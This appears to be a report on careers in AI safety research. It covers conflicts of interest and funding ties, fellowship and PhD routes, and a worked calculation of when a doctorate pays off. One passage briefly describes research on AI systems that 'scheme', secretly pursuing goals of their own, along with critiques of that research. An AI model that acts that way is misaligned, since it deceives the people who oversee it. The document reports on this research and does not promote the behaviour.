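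Social ties are easy to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR has recruited from AI companies, Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and that people in the Bay Area often have friends or partners at the companies their field is supposed to scrutinise. Alex Altair, who had been choosing members of a new research team, told the magazine that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the magazine was willing to criticise its own funder's circle.

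Such ties could affect conclusions. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined claims that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. They noted that a small, tight-knit group had written most of the papers, and warned of "groupthink". They compared this work with studies in the 1970s in which researchers believed they had taught apes to use language, partly because they wanted it to be true. Summerfield's team still thought scheming deserved serious study.

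### Does a career in existential risk bias the answer?

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the writer Alexey Guzey argues that the career itself biases people. He says they would lose their jobs and standing if they discovered that the risk they work on is small, so they will find reasons to go on believing in it. He doubts, for example, that anyone would still listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky if AI turned out not to threaten humanity. He also thinks talented people would do more good by curing diseases or advancing physics.

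Guzey admits that the argument is in one way "stupid", because working to stop an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in ten years would be admirable. He replies that an asteroid is a concrete problem, and that people would deal with it and move on. But until then, their jobs would still depend on the asteroid. His real objection is to risks that nobody can confirm or rule out, because nothing forces the specialist to stop working on them.

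A tenured professor has much less to lose. One who decided that the danger from AI was small could publish that conclusion, keep the job and study something else, whereas an institute's director would have to tell donors that the institute was no longer needed. Professors still have a stake in their specialism, though, as do scientists who study earthquakes or antibiotic resistance. They have reputations and doctoral students to consider, and most people would be reluctant to say publicly that they had wasted 20 years.

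Bostrom is an awkward example for Guzey to give of someone who changed his mind. Guzey says that Bostrom now considers the risks overblown and never centred his whole career on AI. But Bostrom ran an institute for existential risk for 19 years, so his career gave him about as strong a reason to keep worrying as anyone has.

Forecasts offer a better test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Guzey would expect this gap, but the specialists may know more. People who think the risk is small also have little reason to specialise in it, so specialists would give higher figures even if they were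 all honest. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the tournament, which suggests that it was willing to fund research that could count against its own priorities.

### GovAI and DeepMind

GovAI had a more specific conflict of interest after it left Oxford, because Allan Dafoe helped lead it while working at DeepMind. When GovAI announced this plan, a reader pointed out that its research agenda included the question of when governments should take control of AI companies. Such a policy could harm Google's parent company, Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear interest, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI companies.

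GovAI later published formal conflict-of-interest rules, which may have changed since. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict must not offer an opinion either. GovAI also refuses donations from for-profit organisations and any other gift it thinks might compromise its work.

These rules work well for visible decisions, such as whether to publish a finished report, but they can't do much when nobody proposes a report because a popular leader works for the company it would criticise. GovAI was getting most of its money from Open Philanthropy, a non-profit, so the ban on company donations didn't reduce its dependence on one donor. The ban also doesn't cover a personal gift from someone who works for an AI company.

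### Are universities any freer?

Universities take company money too. In work comparing technology firms with the tobacco industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of Britain's Alignment Project.

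The editors of the special issue that included Ahmed's article made the broader accusation that mainstream computer science publishing seems constrained by the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists", according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed told Overthink that the field's donors had also helped to create grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, a public agency that funds university research.

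Governments can also withdraw funding from research because of its subject. When the National Science Foundation cancelled grants in 2025, it singled out work on diversity and misinformation because it no longer matched the agency's priorities. No private funder in this field is known to have ended so many projects at once because of their subject.

Academics also follow fashion. Until recently, most of them dismissed AI alignment as fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics can now face pressure to work on it instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability research on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that among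 the reasons academics had joined in were that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

A tenured professor can ignore funders' preferences and still get paid, an advantage that institute staff lack. A postdoc on an 18-month grant may depend more on a single funder than a researcher at an institute with several donors does. University and institute researchers are still freer than people inside AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there, and that colleagues avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish.

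### Money from Anthropic's staff

In 2026, the expected donations from Anthropic's founders and employees raised a new version of the worry that a few funders decide what the field studies. Some people in the field predicted that these donors would favour technical research alongside AI companies over campaigns to stop the companies, and that anyone who called Anthropic reckless would lose out. This could happen without any donor forbidding criticism, because people who work at Anthropic mostly believe that it is more responsible than its competitors and may prefer institutes that share this belief.

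Shares make the interest more direct. If an employee has promised an institute 50,000 shares, the gift is worth $4.15 million at Anthropic's offer price of $83. If the price falls by $10, the gift loses $500,000 in value. One critical report is unlikely to move the price that much, but an institute that campaigned for strict limits on AI companies would be campaigning for something that could reduce its own income. The problem largely disappears once the donor or the charity has sold the shares.

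The field's existing donors already have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also invested. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined the company. Yet Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. Investors can evidently pay for work that threatens their investment. But Tallinn had worried about AI for many years before he invested, and newer donors may be more influenced by their financial interests.

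Some funders have adopted rules that limit their financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. This removes their financial interest in those companies, but doesn't affect friendships or a donor's personal holdings.

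Refusing all money from Anthropic's staff would leave many institutes as dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna as before. Hundreds of employees choosing grants separately might support work that Coefficient has dropped, although they would still share an employer. An institute could limit the danger by publishing the employers of its larger donors and capping the share of its budget that comes from any one company's staff. With a cap of 10 per cent, an institute that criticised Anthropic could lose all its donors there and still pay most of its researchers.

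Hardly any of the money had arrived by the end of November 2026, so nobody can yet compare what institutes wrote about Anthropic before and after receiving it. Their 2026 publications will be a useful baseline because the institutes already had plenty to write about, including the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

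## How should one person choose between them?

Most people first face this choice early in their careers, when they can apply for a fellowship, a doctorate or both. A fellowship lasts a few months and often leads to a job at an institute or a company, whereas a university career normally requires a doctorate.

### Fellowships and funded doctorates

MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 per cent), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could tick several subjects. Offers went to 6 per cent of those who ticked experimental research, 4 per cent of those who ticked policy and strategy, and 2 per cent of those who ticked computing infrastructure.

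MATS used language models to screen out clearly weak applications, about one in ten, and to score the rest. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. If someone's experience was far from the chosen projects, MATS reduced their research score by 40 per cent. A biologist with 90 points for research might therefore end up with 54, behind a machine-learning student with 60. MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

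GovAI's three-month fellowships are even harder to get, although the odds improved slightly in 2025. GovAI took 36 fellows from 9,700 applications in 2024 and planned to take about 100 in 2026. The fellowship pays £12,000 in London, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, and $21,000 in Washington, according to Ogar's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026 ($21,000 stipend)* (2026).

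AI companies pay much more. Anthropic offers its fellows $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain for four months of safety research. A fellow in London receives about as much in nine weeks as the minimum doctoral stipend for all of 2025–26 set by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, though the stipend is tax-free. However, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, while GovAI and MATS help with them.

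| Route | Length | Pay | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing | 126 offers from 2,203 applications |
| GovAI fellowships | 3 months | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | 81 fellows from 18,000 applications in 2025 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 or £2,310 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Not published |
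| British doctorate with public funding | 3 to 4 years | At least £20,780 a year in 2025–26 | Varies by university |
| US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship | 3 years of a longer doctorate | $37,000 a year | About 1,500 awards across all sciences in 2025 |

A few months may not be long enough to finish a substantial project. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of those who applied in recent groups succeeded, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. With the extension, a fellowship can last as long as a short postdoc.

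### Who calculated the placement rates?

Each programme publishes its own figures, and they count different things. In November 2026, MATS reported on its website that 75 per cent of people who finished before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. In the spring, it had reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. The drop may only mean that the newest graduates have had less time to find jobs.

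In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 former fellows, a response rate of 46 per cent. About half of the 72 were working or interning on alignment. The share among everyone surveyed could have been anywhere from less than a quarter to more than three-quarters, depending on what those who didn't reply were doing. When MATS analysed a 2025 survey with 123 replies, it warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

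GovAI's figure of 60 per cent in longer-term AI governance jobs after a year excludes people who went into other kinds of AI safety work, whom MATS would count as successes. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that over 40 per cent of past fellows had received full-time offers, while Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent. Neither figure shows how many fellows accepted, and both appear to leave out those who found safety jobs elsewhere.

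The most important gap in the evidence is what happened to the applicants the programmes rejected. Someone who can beat 2,000 other applicants would have a good chance of finding a job without the programme. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If it compared their jobs in two years' time with those of the fellows who only just got in, it would have a much better estimate of its own effect.

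Job figures for PhD graduates are more trustworthy because outsiders collect many of them and try to trace every graduate. They are also less encouraging, since few new computer science PhDs have a tenure-track job arranged when they graduate.

### Baum, Critch and 80,000 Hours

Seth Baum of GCRI advises graduate students to put finishing their degrees first. He has seen people neglect their degrees for side projects on catastrophic risk, sometimes because they feel a moral obligation to help immediately. He encourages students who work with GCRI to drop that work whenever they need the time for their degrees. To make finishing easier, he suggests choosing a small piece of a big subject. A student interested in military AI, for example, could study how underwater drones affect anti-submarine warfare.

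Baum also recommends combining one or a few specialisms with enough breadth to work with people from other fields. In his experience, the widest gap is between engineers and natural scientists on one side and policy, social science and the humanities on the other. He himself moved from engineering to a geography doctorate on climate policy and then a postdoc in environmental psychology. He doesn't recommend this route to everyone, and he urges people to get advice from others too.

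Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave narrower advice in a 2018 message published as *Critch on career advice*. He told people who worry about AI to get into a good graduate school for AI research and spend their first years learning whatever would help them understand the risks. He said they shouldn't expect their early projects to help anyone else, but once they knew enough, they should concentrate on research that other safety researchers could use.

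He separated the two stages because he thought people deceive themselves. He compared them to ecologists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree and say they are working on climate change. A department full of such people would appear to be dealing with the problem. One reader replied that students who mostly absorb other people's work may never discover whether they can do original research, and that some are lost when they first have to find their own problem.

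80,000 Hours now puts more emphasis on speed. Its co-founder Ben Todd, who rewrote its career guide in 2026, explained his thinking in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He suggests comparing jobs by their direct impact, the skills and contacts they provide, personal fit, other sources of satisfaction, and what they teach people about which work suits them. He gives less weight to skills and experimentation than he used to, because powerful AI is now forecast to arrive sooner, but he still thinks everyone should plan for at least five to ten years.

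For people who want to move into AI risk work within months, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* recommends taking a short course, choosing between broad kinds of work, and applying widely. It also suggests asking staff at a target organisation what would make someone the best candidate in three months' time. 80,000 Hours' older guide gave more attention to graduate study. It said the choice between academia, think tanks and other non-profits depended on personal fit, the topic and the available jobs, which still seems right.

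All three advisers think beginners should build skills, but they disagree about how long this should take and how soon the work should be useful. Baum wants even a dissertation to have some connection to reducing a risk, and suggests asking practitioners what they need. Critch would let a student produce nothing useful to others for years, provided the student was honest about it. Todd would ask whether the student can spare those years.

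Baum and Critch also disagree about breadth. Baum's mixture of subjects is excellent preparation for a small institute, but a university appointment panel may see it as a lack of depth. Critch's route produces a specialist whom a computer science department could hire. Baum's advice to finish the degree seems sound for anyone who wants a university post, because an unfinished doctorate doesn't qualify them for a professorship. Someone aiming for GovAI or METR could reasonably leave the doctorate after two years for a good job.

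80,000 Hours' advice also depends on its own view of the world. It called its strategic shift towards AI a "bet" and acknowledged that people with different forecasts might disagree. A biologist who wants to prevent pandemics has less reason to hurry than someone whose work depends on AI companies' next few models.

### What a doctorate has to achieve: an illustration

The choice depends on time, because later work is less likely to matter. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that a person's work stops mattering, because AI has made it obsolete or the outcome is already settled, the work has an 85 per cent chance of still mattering after one year and about a 44 per cent chance after five.

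Now compare two people who start with the same ability. One works at an institute and produces the same amount every year. The other does a five-year doctorate and produces nothing until it ends. With a constant h, the first person can expect 44 per cent of a career's useful work to come after the fifth year. The student gives up the other 56 per cent. To catch up, the student must later produce 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3 times as much each year. The general formula is:

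break-even multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − h)⁵

Most students produce something during their five years of training. If this student produces 60 per cent as much as the institute researcher in that time, the required multiple falls to 1.5. The table gives results for other values of h and for shorter training. These numbers are illustrative.

| Yearly chance that the work stops mattering (h) | 3 months, no output | 1 year, no output | 3 years, no output | 5 years, no output | 5 years, 60 per cent output |
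|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

A three-month fellowship is worth trying at any of these values, because a gain of less than 10 per cent is enough to justify it. British doctorates also look much better than American ones for anyone in a hurry, since they can be two years shorter.

Todd made a similar calculation in his interview, saying that a year spent becoming 20 per cent more productive would make up for the lost work after roughly four or five years. Strictly, it would take five further years of work, or six years including the training. In the table, the same year of training just makes up for the lost work at 15 per cent but not at 30 per cent.

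### What the calculation leaves out

People learn at work as well as at university. If the institute researcher improves by 5 per cent a year for the first five years, then at an h of 15 per cent, the student who produces 60 per cent of normal output needs to end up 1.9 times as productive as at the start, rather than 1.5 times. An institute with good senior staff is therefore a better alternative to a doctorate than one where newcomers teach themselves.

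The risk of unemployment, by contrast, favours the doctorate. The calculation assumes that the person without one immediately gets a relevant job, but thousands of applicants are rejected. If that person could expect to spend only 70 per cent of their career in relevant work, the student's break-even multiple would fall to about 0.8, so the doctorate would be worth doing even if it taught the student nothing, provided it led reliably to relevant work.

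A doctorate is also easier to leave than the formula implies. A student who leaves after two years because AI is advancing faster than expected gives up two years' output rather than five, and in many American programmes can take a master's degree. Someone who stays at an institute can still start a doctorate later, but returning to full-time study is harder with a mortgage or children.

Personal fit may matter more than any of this. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that people learn more from asking whether a particular doctorate suits them than from refining their forecasts. That is persuasive when h is low or moderate. Good supervision and a subject they love could easily double someone's productivity, which is more than the factor of 1.5 required when h is 15 per cent. But when h is 30 per cent, fit would have to make an enormous difference to justify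 five unproductive years, so forecasts can't be ignored completely.

Funding for computing power also affects fit. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, someone who left a PhD says they often had ideas for experiments but lacked the computing power to run them. A student whose ideas need large models should ask about this before accepting a place, though it will hardly matter to someone who proves theorems.

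### How far apart are the forecasts?

Nobody knows the right value of h, and people who study AI progress disagree widely about it. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, thinks anyone starting a PhD now is already too late. "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD," he said, according to Fortune.

Todd plans for three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within one to four years, and the systems they build then speed up progress further. In the middle one, AI research is automated in the early 2030s, and very powerful AI follows by the end of that decade. In the slowest, which he considers increasingly unlikely, progress stalls until somebody finds a new method or the world can afford much more computing power.

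The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, is known for the fast scenario because it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI systems taking over AI research. But even its forecasters are very uncertain. Todd recalled that they gave an 80 per cent chance of powerful AI arriving between about 2027 and 2050, which leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance that it comes later.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 at 80 per cent, and that its median expert gave 2050 as the median date if it does arrive. The institute's standard was demanding, since AGI had to outperform at least 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially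 underestimating AI progress.

These forecasts imply very different values of h. On the panel's figures, AGI has about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, or roughly 2 per cent a year if the chance is spread evenly. For someone who expects a 50 per cent chance of decisive changes within four years, h is about 16 per cent a year. But a person's work may still matter after AGI arrives. Todd thinks there could still be important things to do 10 or 15 years afterwards if change is slow.

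Someone torn between the two views shouldn't simply average the multiples they imply. A student might give equal chances to an h of 5 per cent and an h of 30 per cent. To break even, a five-year doctorate with no output would need a multiple of 1.3 in the slow world and 5.9 in the fast one, which average 3.6. Over both worlds together, it would need only about 1.5, because most of the student's useful career would take place in the slow world.

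This gives some support to David Krueger's argument for planning around futures with more time. Anyone who thinks each person's work would matter less in a slow, more crowded world should give the fast world more weight and accept a higher multiple.

### Will AI systems do the junior work?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their results in both case studies. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

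Two papers are very little evidence, and newer models are already available, but the division between engineering and judgement still matters to beginners. New researchers often start by writing code, cleaning data and repeating known experiments for someone more senior. If an agent can do that work for a few hundred dollars, an institute on short grants has less reason to pay a beginner to do it, and beginners lose a common way to develop judgement. A university has more reason to keep teaching beginners, because training researchers is part of its purpose.

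The programmes haven't yet cut their places. GovAI expected to support 18 to 20 research scholars in 2026, up from 15, as well as its extra fellows. It also opened a non-research track and listed operations, communications, research management and policy engagement among the field's most in-demand roles. Baum has long said that research managers are in short supply because many researchers would rather work alone.

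Agents could also make a good junior researcher more valuable. Someone who can tell a sound result from a plausible mistake might supervise several agents and finish in a month what used to take a term. Applicants would benefit from practising this judgement and showing employers a question they chose and a result they checked themselves. A doctorate spent mainly on engineering for a supervisor's project now looks riskier than one that gives the student real choices.

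A person's h depends partly on the job. A job running standard experiments may become obsolete years before one that depends on officials' trust, and someone can choose the wrong kind at either an institute or a university.

### Moving between employers

Some people keep a university post while they work elsewhere, as Krueger and Eva Vivalt did by taking leave. This is usually easiest for people with permanent posts. A university can also refuse, as Oxford did with Allan Dafoe.

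Short visits work for more people. GovAI can sometimes adjust its fellowships for senior academics who couldn't otherwise attend. On its non-research track, fellows have worked on projects from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so they can get to know a government body or a university group while an independent institute pays them. Anthropic is less flexible. It accepted people with coursework or other obligations into its first group of fellows in 2025, but only if they could also spend 40 hours a week on their research.

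Moving from a university to an institute is fairly easy at any stage, because institutes rely heavily on work tests and value research experience. Moving from an institute to a doctorate is common, and many former GovAI fellows have done it. In the 2024 survey, one former MATS fellow had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis. Another was a postdoc who was working on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

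Moving from an institute to a permanent academic post is much harder than moving the other way, because appointment panels seldom give weight to policy reports. Someone who might want to return to academia should try to publish a peer-reviewed paper every year or two and keep in touch with academics who could write references. A part-time university affiliation can help with library access and finding collaborators, but it rarely comes with a salary or a promise of a job.

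Doing a doctorate before joining an institute keeps more options open, but joining the institute first saves time if the job turns out well. People with little money or an insecure visa may have to choose whichever contract lasts longest.

### Three people with different choices

These people are invented, but their circumstances are common.

A 23-year-old philosopher wants to work on what people owe to future generations. She has a funded doctoral place in a department where most graduates get permanent posts, and no offer from an institute. She thinks the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are about right. At an h of 2 per cent, even five years without output would be worthwhile if they made her about 11 per cent more productive, and a philosophy doctorate would probably do more than that. She should accept the place and apply for summer fellowships. If her only offer came from a department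 where fewer than one in five graduates get permanent posts, she should apply elsewhere again before committing.

A 29-year-old software engineer has trained language models at work and wants to test them for dangerous behaviour. He expects an even chance of decisive changes within three years, which implies an h of about 21 per cent. He has offers of a place at MATS and a five-year doctorate at a university. Even if he produced 60 per cent of his normal output as a student, the doctorate would have to make him nearly twice as productive afterwards to make up for the lost output. He would do better to go to MATS and then join an institute with enough funding for at least a year. He can risk a short contract because companies would hire him if it ended, and he could still apply for a doctorate at 31 if progress were slower than he expected.

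A 42-year-old political scientist has a permanent post at a British university, two children and a growing interest in AI regulation. An independent institute has offered her a two-year job at a higher salary. She already has a doctorate, and few universities would give her another permanent post if she resigned and then changed her mind. She should ask for two years' unpaid leave and take the institute job if the university agrees. If it refuses, she could ask to work at the institute one day a week, which would be enough to write a report with its staff and find out whether ministers' advisers want her expertise.
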